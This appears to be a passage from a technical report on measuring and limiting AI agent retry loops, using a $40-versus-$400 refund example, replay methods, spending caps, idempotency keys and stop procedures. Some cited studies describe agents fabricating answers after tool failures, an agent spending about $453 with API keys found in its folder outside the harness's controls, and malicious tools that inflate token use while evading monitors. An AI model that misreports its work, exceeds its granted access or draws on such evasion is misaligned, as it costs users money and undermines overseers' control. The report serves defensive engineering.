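The loop was active in both runs of each pair, so the 22-point rise measures the effect of the error but not the loop's share of it. Gurram's results also show a risk in step 6. When three language models judged the same pairs, the error seemed to raise the failure rate by only 2.5 points. The models compared each answer with a task description that didn't contain the correct values. The 22-point figure came from a program that checked the actual calls and results.

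### The refund example as a two-by-two table

In all four runs of the refund example, the payment service accepts every request, but every reply gets lost. Only the amount and the retries vary. The table shows the money lost.

| | No retries | Up to three attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Model enters $40 (correct) | $0 | $80 |
| Model enters $400 (error) | $360 | $1,160 |

The error alone costs $360 and the retries alone cost $80, for a total of $440. The remaining $720 is what statisticians call an interaction. It appears only when both are present, because each of the two repeats overpays by another $360. The amplification factor of 3.2 uses only the bottom row, so it doesn't show that the retries would have cost $80 even with the correct amount.

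The table also shows how much each fix would save. Correcting the amount but keeping the retries saves 1,160 − 80 = $1,080. Removing the retries but keeping the wrong amount saves 1,160 − 360 = $800. These savings add up to $1,880, more than the whole loss, because either fix alone prevents the $720, so the sum counts it twice. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, found the same double counting in a simulated run that failed only if two steps both went wrong.

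If somebody needs shares that add up to the total, the usual method is the Shapley value. It introduces the factors one at a time in every possible order and averages what each one adds:

| Order | Added by the model's error | Added by the retry loop |
|---|---|---|
| Error first | $360 | $800 |
| Retries first | $1,080 | $80 |
| Average | $720 | $440 |

With two factors, this splits the $720 interaction equally between them. The model's share is $360 + $360 = $720, and the loop's is $80 + $360 = $440.

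This split is a convention. According to *Compositional RL* (2026), the Shapley value is the only rule that meets four conditions: the shares add up to the total, interchangeable parts get equal shares, a part that never changes the outcome gets nothing, and shares add up when cases are combined. These conditions are reasonable, but a company could equally decide that payment tools should never resend requests and assign the whole $720 to the retries, and no experiment could prove that choice wrong.

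The shares can also mislead. With the 27 attempts that three nested retry layers allow, the same split assigns $5,040 to the model's error and $5,720 to the loop. The model's share is seven times as large as before, although the model made the same mistake. *CO-GRAFT* (2026), a study of search agents, found that improving one model's reasoning alone gained 0.1 points, but the improvement's Shapley value was 10.3 because it helped mainly when combined with other parts. It is safer to report all four cells and add the split only if someone asks.

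Interactions can also be negative. In *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, Lia and Dipta (2026) tested 16 models on tasks in simulated apps and added four hazards, such as a failed write that doesn't reveal whether it took effect. The drops in success rate from each hazard alone added up to 67.3 points, but all four together lowered it by only 38.2, probably because they often broke the same tasks. The interaction is also negative when a loop catches errors, as when a checker stops the $400 payment in time.

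### What to hold fixed

The four runs must use the same model version, settings, instructions, tool descriptions and permissions. Every other loop must behave the same way, and tool failures must occur at the same points. Starting from a saved state helps because, as *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) points out, a rerun of the whole task may diverge for reasons unrelated to the change under test.

Turning off a retry loop can also change how the error message looks, and the model may respond to that difference. In *Same Error, Different Recovery*, Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) kept the failure and the guidance the same and varied how the conversation presented them. Removing the failed call from the history made some Llama models much worse at stopping when an error couldn't be fixed. Keeping the call and adding the guidance as a new user message avoided the problem.

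A saved state may also be incomplete. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, saved 24 states in a test environment whose tools fail at random, and used a fixed program in place of the model. Copies restored from the same state always matched each other, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when 5% of tool calls failed, and in 20 when 20% failed. The saved states didn't include the position in the random number sequence that determined which calls would fail, and restoring it removed every difference.

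Comparing two restored copies would not have revealed this problem, and neither would comparing final scores, which were the same throughout. Before inserting an error, a tester should therefore restore the state, change nothing, and check that the run continues as the original did. Pakhomov and Nijkamp found no earlier replay method with a reported measurement of how often restored runs matched the originals in this check.

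### Why to simulate the tools

After a real payment or e-mail, the next run can't start from the same state. A simulated service can be reset between runs, and it records every action, including any the agent doesn't report. It can also control time. In Li's simulator, a delayed request takes effect 90 simulated seconds after the agent sends it, whatever the agent does in the meantime.

The simulation has to copy the service's rules on duplicates. If the real service ignores repeated refunds and the simulated one doesn't, the test will overstate the loop's harm. A compromise is to use real software in a closed environment. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, gave agents real files, databases and a local web server in a new folder for each run, then caused failures such as denied permissions and truncated results.

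Their experiment also shows why testers should confirm that an inserted fault took effect. In 118 of 2,100 runs, the agent never made the call that was supposed to fail. The truncation fault triggered in 307 runs but changed nothing in 84 of them.

Even when a fault takes effect, the agent may have different information in different runs. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gave agents false information, such as a message that a flight change had succeeded. In 44 runs, the agent relied on the false information and also saw evidence against it at some point. In just 17 of those runs, the evidence arrived before the agent first used the affected fact. In the other 27, the evidence is in the log but arrived too late for the agent to consider before that first use.

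The tester should also vary what happened to the first request, because a test that includes only lost replies will make every retry look harmful. If the first refund request in the example never reached the payment service, turning off the retries would leave the customer without the $40 refund. RetryBench, by Liu and colleagues, replays the same recovery choice in several simulated worlds that look identical to the agent, so that a lucky retry doesn't count as a justified one.

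### Why one run per cell isn't enough

Shah notes that hosted models vary from run to run even at the setting meant to remove randomness. Rerunning an agent from a given step also lets every later step turn out differently. A single pair of runs could therefore differ by hundreds of dollars for reasons unrelated to the loop.

*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports results for the same models on 15 customer-service tasks, with only the harness's strategy setting changed. GPT-4o's score moved by up to 0.267, or four tasks, but the noise from running each task only once was about 0.133, or two tasks.

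For automatic retries, a tester can remove the model's randomness by recording its outputs and replaying them. Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, recorded 96 model responses and replayed them through several versions of a harness while causing crashes and repeated deliveries. The three simpler versions each performed an action more than once in 117 of 200 trials. A version that combined several safeguards, including a record of past actions and duplicate detection in the target service, did so in none. The model's outputs were identical, so the harness must have caused the difference. But a recorded output can't respond to a new result, so this method doesn't work for loops in which the model chooses the next attempt.

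### What studies of loops and harnesses have found

Studies that add or remove a retry loop get very different results depending on the fault. *HiveMind* (2026) replayed a workload of 11 agents sharing a limited model service, and turning retries on reduced the number of agents that failed from 7 to almost none. In *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026), agents recovered from a temporary tool outage in at least 39 of 40 runs per design, using an average of 363 to 1,138 extra tokens.

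Extra retries may also make no difference. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) added limited retries to a coding agent on 102 tasks, but the agent had recovered from every temporary failure of its test environment without them.

Retries do the most damage when the action may already have happened. Mansoor and colleagues compared an agent that simply retried with one that first checked whether the action had taken effect. As they made faults more severe, the share of runs with a duplicate action rose from 32% to 52% to 76% for the agent that simply retried, and from 0% to 16% to 20% for the one that checked first.

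Counting retries in ordinary logs can't establish the effect of retrying. In Kaynar and colleagues' runs with lasting faults, agents that repeated a failing call at most once gave a made-up answer in 20.7% of cases, compared with 7.0% for agents that repeated it three or more times. Nobody assigned the number of retries, so the difference has more than one possible explanation. Retrying might make agents more honest, but an agent that notices a failure is also probably more likely both to retry and to admit that it couldn't finish. Only a comparison with retries on and off could separate the two explanations.

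In October 2026, Woo and colleagues surveyed the retry handlers built into popular agent frameworks and found no controlled evaluation of them, so operators who use these handlers have to run the test themselves.

More studies compare whole harnesses with the model held fixed, but their results conflict. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites a benchmark on which Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% with one harness and 34% with another. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), which tested newer models on coding tasks, the harness explained only 0.3% of the variation in success. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how consistent model rankings were across harnesses and found scores from 0.151 on one benchmark to 0.852 on another, where 1 is perfect agreement.

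A harness that hardly affects success can still affect token use. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, the model Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task with one harness and 2.6 million with another. The comparison can't show whether a loop caused the difference, because harnesses differ in many ways.

Comparing existing harnesses can also miss a harmful loop if none of them contains it. Li ran the same models in three commercial agent programs and a minimal loop, and the choice of harness accounted for at most 3% of the explained variation in duplicates. But when Li tested silent retries separately, they made the results much worse.

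Each loop tested separately doubles the number of combinations to run. An error and four loops, each present or absent, make 2⁵ = 32 combinations. *Toward Evidence-Based Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) describes a plan to study five harness features with only 16 of the 32 combinations, chosen so that the effects of single features and pairs can still be told apart. This works if interactions among three or more features matter little, which isn't true of nested retries because their attempts multiply. A tester should therefore run all the combinations of nested retry layers.

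### Sampling for rare runaways

Even many repeated runs can mislead if the worst outcome is rare. Suppose that 99 of 100 runs cost $1 each and one costs $2,000. The average is about $21, which is far from what any run cost. If 1% of all runs are runaways like this, there is a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) that another 100 runs will contain none and average $1.

A report should therefore give the median loss, the few largest losses, and the share of runs that hit each limit. The share matters because a run stopped at a $5 limit is recorded as costing $5, even if it would have spent more without the limit. In Lia and Dipta's experiment, fewer than 1% of runs reached the 70-step limit, so the limit explained almost none of the added failures. The report should also include the cost of failed runs. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, the median failed run wrote 1.6 to 2.0 times as many tokens as the median successful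 one.

A system can have a runaway rate above zero even if a sample of its runs contains no runaways. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. With n = 100, this chance is 5% when *p* is about 3%, so 100 clean runs still allow a rate of up to about 3% at 95% confidence. In general, the upper limit is roughly 3 ÷ n, so ruling out a rate of 1% takes about 300 clean runs, and ruling out 0.1% takes about 3,000.

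Runs of similar tasks provide less information than this formula assumes. In Li's tests, GPT-6 Astra produced no duplicates in about 200 runs with faults that a check could resolve. The formula would put the upper limit on the duplicate rate at about 1.5%, but Li reports 9% because the runs came from only twelve task templates, and runs from the same template tended to succeed or fail together. Varying the tasks therefore provides more information than repeating one task hundreds of times.

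A tester can also make runaways more frequent by creating conditions that cause them, such as a payment service that never replies. If 20% of runs become runaways under that fault, and the fault affects 0.5% of real runs, the expected rate of runaways from it in real use is 0.2 × 0.005 = 0.1%. A tester would need thousands of ordinary runs to detect a rate that low. The estimate depends on an accurate figure for how often the fault occurs, and it leaves out runaways with other causes.

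### Loops that an outsider provokes

Outsiders can also cause runaways, either with ordinary inputs, as Hou and colleagues assume, or with a malicious tool. In *Beyond Max Tokens*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested six models with tools that drew the agent into a long series of calls before returning the correct result. Output per task grew by a factor of up to 658, from 87 tokens to 57,255 for one model.

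The agents usually still completed their tasks. With Llama-3.3-70B on one benchmark, the success rate was 98.1% with benign tools. With the malicious ones, 96.2% of runs succeeded with inflated token use, and the average output rose from 260 to 81,830 tokens. A test that recorded only success would have found almost no change. Automated monitors for suspicious behaviour flagged fewer than 3% of the runs, probably because each call looked like a normal part of the task. Limits on tokens and tool calls capped usage but didn't reveal the attack.

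These were older models in a simulator, so 658 isn't a forecast for current agents. It also doesn't measure how much the loop amplifies an error, because the loop was still active in the baseline run with a trusted tool. But with any model, a test that checks only whether the final answer is correct can miss a rise in cost. A tester should therefore record the cost of each task with trusted tools and compare later runs with it, even when the final answers are correct.

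## Setting limits that stop a loop

Every limit counts something, such as attempts, seconds or dollars, and misses whatever it doesn't count. Most agents therefore need several limits.

| Limit | What it stops | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Attempt cap | Repeats by one layer of the software | Repeats by other layers, and new requests from the model |
| Backoff (longer waits after each failure) | Bursts of requests to an overloaded service | Slow loops, and loops in which every call succeeds |
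| Retry budget shared by all layers | Multiplication of attempts | Repeats that the harness takes for a new action |
| Idempotency key | A second effect from the same request | A wrong first request |
| Detection of repeats or lack of progress | Identical calls, sudden growth of the context | Slightly varied calls, steady growth |
| Step or time cap | Long runs | Fast damage, and background work outside the run |
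| Spending cap | Further paid calls | Harmful actions that cost nothing, and other accounts |
| Approval by a person | Irreversible actions that the person recognises as wrong | Actions that look harmless, and mistakes the person shares |

Any of these must also enclose the whole feedback path, since an outer loop that resets the counter cancels the limit.

### Counting effects instead of calls

The refund agent's three retry layers, with three attempts each, allowed 27 payments. To prevent this, the harness can keep one counter for "refund for order 1190" and make every layer check and update it before sending anything. A limit of three then allows only three payments, and the worst-case loss from the $400 mistake falls from $10,760 to $1,160. The counter also has to cover new requests from the model for the same order. A simpler alternative is to switch off retries in every layer but one.

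Separate retry settings for different kinds of failure are common. OpenAI's *示例配置*, a sample configuration file for Codex, lists defaults of four retries for a failed request and five for an interrupted response stream. If each reconnection sends a new request with its own retries, there could be six requests with up to five attempts each, or 30 attempts in total.

An idempotency key, a unique label that the harness attaches to a request, can prevent the remaining duplicates. A service that has already processed a request with that label returns the original result instead of processing the request again. If all three attempts carry the same key, the loss falls to the $360 caused by the model's mistake, which no limit on repetition can prevent.

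The key works only if every retry of a payment uses the same one. The harness should build it from the order and the purpose of the payment, and save it before the first attempt so that it survives a crash. If the model generates the key, or the harness creates a new one for each call, a reworded request counts as new. A key based on the order number alone would block a legitimate second refund.

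Interrupting a turn can also cause duplicate actions. *fix: prevent repeating interrupted turns* (Graika, jif-oai and Traut) changed Codex so that the harness adds a hidden marker to the conversation when a turn is interrupted. The marker is meant to keep later turns from repeating that turn's actions, but it only informs the model, so a payment still needs an idempotency key.

### What backoff does

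Backoff mainly protects the service that receives the requests. If the waits start at one second and double each time, 12 attempts fit into an hour, but about 124 fit if the harness caps each wait at 30 seconds. Quick retries are also a poor response to a timeout. In Li's simulator, a delayed request took effect after 90 seconds, but an agent that waited one second and then two would send all three attempts within a few seconds. It would be better to wait longer and check the account before sending anything again.

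Some errors don't go away however long the harness waits. The web error code 429 usually means "too many requests", but OpenAI's *Troubleshooting API rate limits and 429 errors* shows that it also covers exhausted credit and spending limits. The harness has to read the more specific code in the response to tell these cases apart. When traffic rises too quickly or a model is overloaded, OpenAI's *Changelog* tells developers to wait at least as long as the response specifies, and to use exponential backoff if it doesn't specify a wait.

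### Loops that look like work

A simple detector stops the run after, say, three identical tool calls. It would miss the database agent, whose repeated queries differed slightly.

Another approach is to measure the context. *Persistent Billable State* (2026), a paper on attacks that inflate an agent's bill, describes a detector based on the number of input tokens at each turn. If p₁ is the number at the first turn and Δp the increase since the previous turn, the detector triggers when

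Δp > τ_abs, or (Δp ÷ p₁ > θ and Δp > τ_min)

The strict version sets τ_abs to 5,000 tokens, θ to 2 and τ_min to 2,000. It catches a tool that suddenly returns a very long text. But the loop in the earlier cost example adds exactly 2,000 tokens per iteration, which never exceeds either token threshold. It could therefore read 10.9 million tokens in a hundred iterations without triggering the detector.

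The paper combines the detector with a limit on total input tokens. Even its loosest setting, 200,000 tokens per session, would stop that loop at the eleventh iteration. It would also stop a lot of useful work, since the model Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved coding task in the one of two harnesses that used fewer tokens.

Step and time caps work without judging whether the agent is making progress, but they don't limit the damage per minute. The accounting agent made about 15,000 calls in under an hour at a cost of $50,000, so a ten-minute limit would still have allowed roughly 2,500 calls and $8,300. Time caps may also stop a run late. Docker's agent software, according to *Budget*, its documentation for spending limits, checks the time limit only between turns and doesn't interrupt a model call or tool that has already started.

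### An alert is not a cap

In *My codex session hit its subscription limit*, the user whose agent spent about $453 in one day had set a monthly spending limit of $600, with alerts at 80% and 100%. The July bill was $812.47. During the incident, the account also charged the user's card three times to top up its credit, for a total of $329.25. The user says the limit behaved like a notification, but doesn't claim that it malfunctioned.

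The agent's spending limit was probably only an alert. OpenAI's *Spend limits* explains that alerts "do not enforce a cap" and that traffic continues after one is triggered. An administrator must turn on a separate hard limit to block requests. OpenAI added hard limits on 22 July 2026, three days after the agent's spending.

What the setting does has changed over time. *15th May 2024*, an entry on Willison's blog, quotes interface text in which OpenAI promised to reject requests once a project exceeded its monthly limit. In the later forum thread *Project limits not being respected*, a developer reports that organisation-wide limits had silently become notifications, and describes plans to build a replacement. So it's worth testing a cap by setting a very low one on a spare project and making calls until one fails. OpenAI warns that even a hard limit can allow a little extra usage.

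A working $600 cap would have helped this user less than it seems. The rest of July's traffic cost about $359, so the agent could have spent at least $241 before the cap took effect. The cap would then have stopped the user's own application too, because it covered the whole organisation.

A smaller cap on the agent's own project or key would fit better. OpenAI lists an error for keys that reach their own monthly limit, so per-key caps exist. But no cap at OpenAI would have stopped the work the agent sent to Google.

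The agent could spend the money because its scripts read the keys from a configuration file in its working folder. The calls those scripts made never passed through Codex's own controls. Keeping the keys out of the agent's reach would have prevented the incident, and OpenAI's sample configuration includes an example rule that denies access to such files.

### Capping a cost that isn't known in advance

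*Agent Contracts* (2026), which proposes formal resource limits for agents, notes that a call's token use is known only after the call completes. Many caps therefore check the total after each call. The cost limit in *Persistent Billable State*, for example, stops later calls but not the one that exceeded it.

A stricter cap treats each call like a hotel deposit:

1. The harness estimates the most the call could cost, from the length of the input and the maximum length of the output.
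2. If the estimate exceeds the remaining balance, the harness refuses the call.
3. Otherwise, it subtracts the estimate from the balance before sending the call.
4. When the provider reports the actual cost, the harness refunds the difference.

Suppose the balance is 50 cents, the estimate is 20 cents and the call costs 5. The balance drops to 30 cents during the call and rises to 45 afterwards. As long as no estimate is too low, total spending can't exceed the budget.

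Step 3 has to reserve the money, not just check that it is there, or several sub-agents could spend the same balance. *Agent libOS* (2026), a design for software that runs agents, keeps checking and reserving separate. It also specifies charging the full estimate if a call may have gone through but its cost is unknown. The harness shouldn't refund a reservation just because the reply timed out.

Khan tested this approach on a retry loop with a budget of two cents and Claude Sonnet 4, an older model. Five existing mechanisms, including the step limits in LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen and two cost trackers that check after each call, exceeded the budget in all 30 runs. Khan's own library, which reserves money before each call, never exceeded it. The 30 runs were nearly identical, as in Khan's test of shared budgets, so the 160 further runs with varying randomness are more convincing. Those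 runs produced no overspending and no wrongful refusals.

The library's compiler checks, which guard against races between agents, made no difference for a single agent. A four-line Python counter with the same estimate also stayed within budget in all 30 runs. The quality of the estimate mattered more, and a Python version with a cruder estimate overspent.

A safe estimate is usually much too high. Khan's default reserved four to six times the actual cost. In a live test with a five-cent budget, the program completed 22 of 40 tasks and refused 18, although it had spent only 4.04 cents. The unspent cent would have paid for about five more tasks at the average price, but it was less than the estimate for one. With a very small budget, the harness may refuse every task.

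High cost estimates also restrict parallel work. With 50 cents available, an estimate of 20 cents per call lets only two agents make calls at the same time, even if each call actually costs 5 cents and ten would fit. In Khan's tests, using the provider's token counter brought the estimate to within about 10% of the actual cost but added roughly one to two seconds to each call.

The guarantee doesn't cover models that reason before they answer. Providers charge for hidden reasoning tokens, and according to Khan, the maximum output length doesn't limit these. This is a serious gap, because most leading models now reason, and OpenAI doesn't let developers switch reasoning off in GPT-6 Astra. For such models, Khan recommends using the provider's reasoning controls as the main limit and the reservation as a secondary one.

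A dollar cap also depends on correct prices. Docker's software treats a model without pricing data as free, though it displays a warning.

### The shared budget in Codex

Codex has a token budget that covers an agent and all its sub-agents. In OpenAI's sample configuration, the feature is "under development and off by default". An operator who switches it on must set a limit. The harness then reminds the model of the remaining budget, by default each time another 10% is used. Input and output tokens can have different weights, so that cheaper input uses less of the budget.

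*Add rollout token budget configuration* (rka-oai, 2026) applies one token limit to all the agent threads in a run. In the change that implements the accounting (rka-oai, 2026), every thread subtracts from the same ledger when a response completes. Once the ledger is empty, each thread can finish its current response and then aborts (rka-oai, 2026, *Abort turns when rollout budgets expire*). The harness records the turn as aborted, not completed.

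Because all the agents in a run share the budget, the run can't get more tokens by starting more sub-agents. Docker gives the same reason for making agents share a budget. But Codex subtracts tokens only after they have been used, so parallel agents can exceed the limit. If ten agents each have a 50,000-token response in progress when 1,000 tokens remain, the run ends 499,000 tokens over budget. The sub-agents also have no separate allowances, according to the independent guide *Rollout Token Budgets*, so one of them can use the whole budget.

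The reminders may help an agent finish in time, but they aren't a limit. *Agent Contracts* calls such messages best-effort because agents may ignore them. Like Codex's other controls, the budget wouldn't have stopped the $453 of paid requests.

### Approval before irreversible actions

Requiring a person's approval is the only limit in the table that can stop a wrong action the first time. Whether it does depends on who decides when approval is needed. In Codex, the model decides by default, according to OpenAI's sample configuration. A stricter setting allows only known-safe, read-only commands to run without approval. The harness should always require approval for payments and deletions.

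People also approve bad actions. In the experiment by Shapira and colleagues, the researcher twice approved the reset that left the agent without e-mail access. A person, like the executor that received only "credit $40 to account 5521", can't judge an action without knowing the reason for it. The request for approval should therefore include that reason, the original records, and the number of times the agent has already tried.

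Asking for approval too often creates its own problems. In the discussion of the $812.47 bill, a developer suggested approving a limited amount for each task, and the user agreed that people would just click through a plain confirmation box. Approving "up to $40 for order 1190, once" would let the refund agent retry with the same idempotency key but block both the $400 payment and a second refund.

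### When another attempt isn't worth it

For attempts that do little harm, the limit can come from their cost. In the earlier model, with a share *s* of hopeless errors and a chance *p* of fixing any other, the chance that the next attempt works after *k* failures is

a(k) = p(1 − s)(1 − p)^k ÷ [s + (1 − s)(1 − p)^k]

If success has value *V* and an attempt has cost *c*, another attempt is worth making as long as a(k) × V > c. The chance of success, a(k), falls with every failure, so the prospect of later attempts can't justify one that isn't worth making now.

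Suppose the task is worth $1 and each attempt costs $0.10. Suppose also that there is a 30% chance that every attempt will fail (s = 0.3), and that otherwise each attempt has a 50% chance of success (p = 0.5). Another attempt is worth making only if its chance of success is above 10%. After three failures the chance is 11%, so a fourth attempt is just worth making. After the fourth failure it falls to 6%, so the harness should stop.

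An attempt can also do harm. If the expected harm is *h*, the condition becomes a(k) × V > c + h. A 2% risk of causing $5 of damage gives h = $0.10, which doubles the required chance to 20%:

| Failures so far | Chance that the next attempt works | Expected gain without harm | Expected gain with $0.10 of expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35% | 25 cents | 15 cents |
| 1 | 27% | 17 cents | 7 cents |
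| 2 | 18% | 8 cents | −2 cents |
| 3 | 11% | 1 cent | −9 cents |
| 4 | 6% | −4 cents | −14 cents |

The harness should now stop after the second failure. If each attempt has a 2% risk of a wrong refund that loses $360, the expected loss is $7.20 per attempt, so even the first attempt isn't worth making without a check.

The right limit depends on *s*, which operators rarely know exactly. When retries cause no harm, the harness should stop after six failures if *s* = 0.1, but after two if *s* = 0.5. A limit based on an estimate of *s* from the agent's logs is therefore better than a habitual limit of three. The harness should also stop earlier than the formula indicates because the growing context raises *c* and may lower *p*.

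### The cost of tight limits

A strong objection to tight limits is that they end long tasks that would have succeeded and can interrupt an agent while it is correcting a mistake. A limit based on the typical recovery in Duan and colleagues' runs would have cut off the recovery that took 78 steps. A company that keeps losing useful work this way will probably raise or remove the limit.

It would help to know, when an error occurs, whether the agent will recover. Duan and colleagues built a predictor of this that reads the task and up to five recent steps. They measured it by Macro-F1, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms and weights recovery and non-recovery equally. On errors by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the predictor scored 73.5%, compared with 68.8% for simply asking a language model. The scores were 74.2% and 72.9% for errors by Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 73.0% and 61.7% for errors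 by Kimi K2.5.

The figures for Sonnet 4.5 correspond to 63 errors, 23 of which the agent never resolved. On average, the predictor would have flagged about 15 of those 23, along with around six of the 40 errors that the agent later fixed.

That is good enough to decide which runs a person should look at first, but not to end runs automatically. The team also never intervened in a run, so it isn't known whether acting on the predictions would have improved the results, and an agent that won't recover by itself may not recover with help.

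Setting different limits for different actions answers the objection better. Reading files and running tests in a sandbox can have a high limit, because extra attempts do little harm. Payments, deletions and messages need a low one, because an agent recovering from an error rarely needs to issue a third refund. The agent can then take 78 steps to get back to the right page while its payments stay tightly limited.

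### What should happen at the limit

A limit can cause harm itself if the run stops in the middle of an action or if another loop simply starts it again. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a survey of agents that operate computer networks, describes a budget as a fixed point at which an agent has to stop, escalate or roll back. Rolling back is riskier than it sounds, because undoing an action is another action that can fail. Unless somebody has tested the rollback, the harness should do the following:

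1. **Stop starting new actions.** It should let a file write finish, but also end any sub-agents, background scripts and scheduled jobs that belong to the run.
2. **Record unclear results as unclear.** A payment without a reply may have gone through. *Agent libOS* notes that a failure in the accounting can't undo an external effect, and keeps the open reservation on record for later recovery.
3. **Report the true state from its own records.** The model's summary can be an addition, but it may leave things out.
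4. **Mark the run as stopped.** If the record says "completed", nobody will look at it, and if it says "failed", an outer loop may retry it. Docker's software uses a separate status for runs that exceed their budget and names the limit that stopped them.
5. **Wait for a person.** Neither the model nor the completion test should be able to restart the run.

A good report from the refund agent would be: "I stopped after all 3 allowed attempts to refund $40 for order 1190. The payment service confirmed none of them. The customer may already have the money, so check the account before sending another refund."

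Restarting should also take more than a click on "continue". Docker's software offers no such prompt after a budget stop, so the user has to change the limit in the settings. The counters for payments and other irreversible actions should carry over between restarts, or each one would allow three more refunds. The person should change something before trying again, for example by adding a missing permission or correcting a wrong fact in the plan, because with the values used above, retrying will never fix 87% of the errors that remain after four failures.
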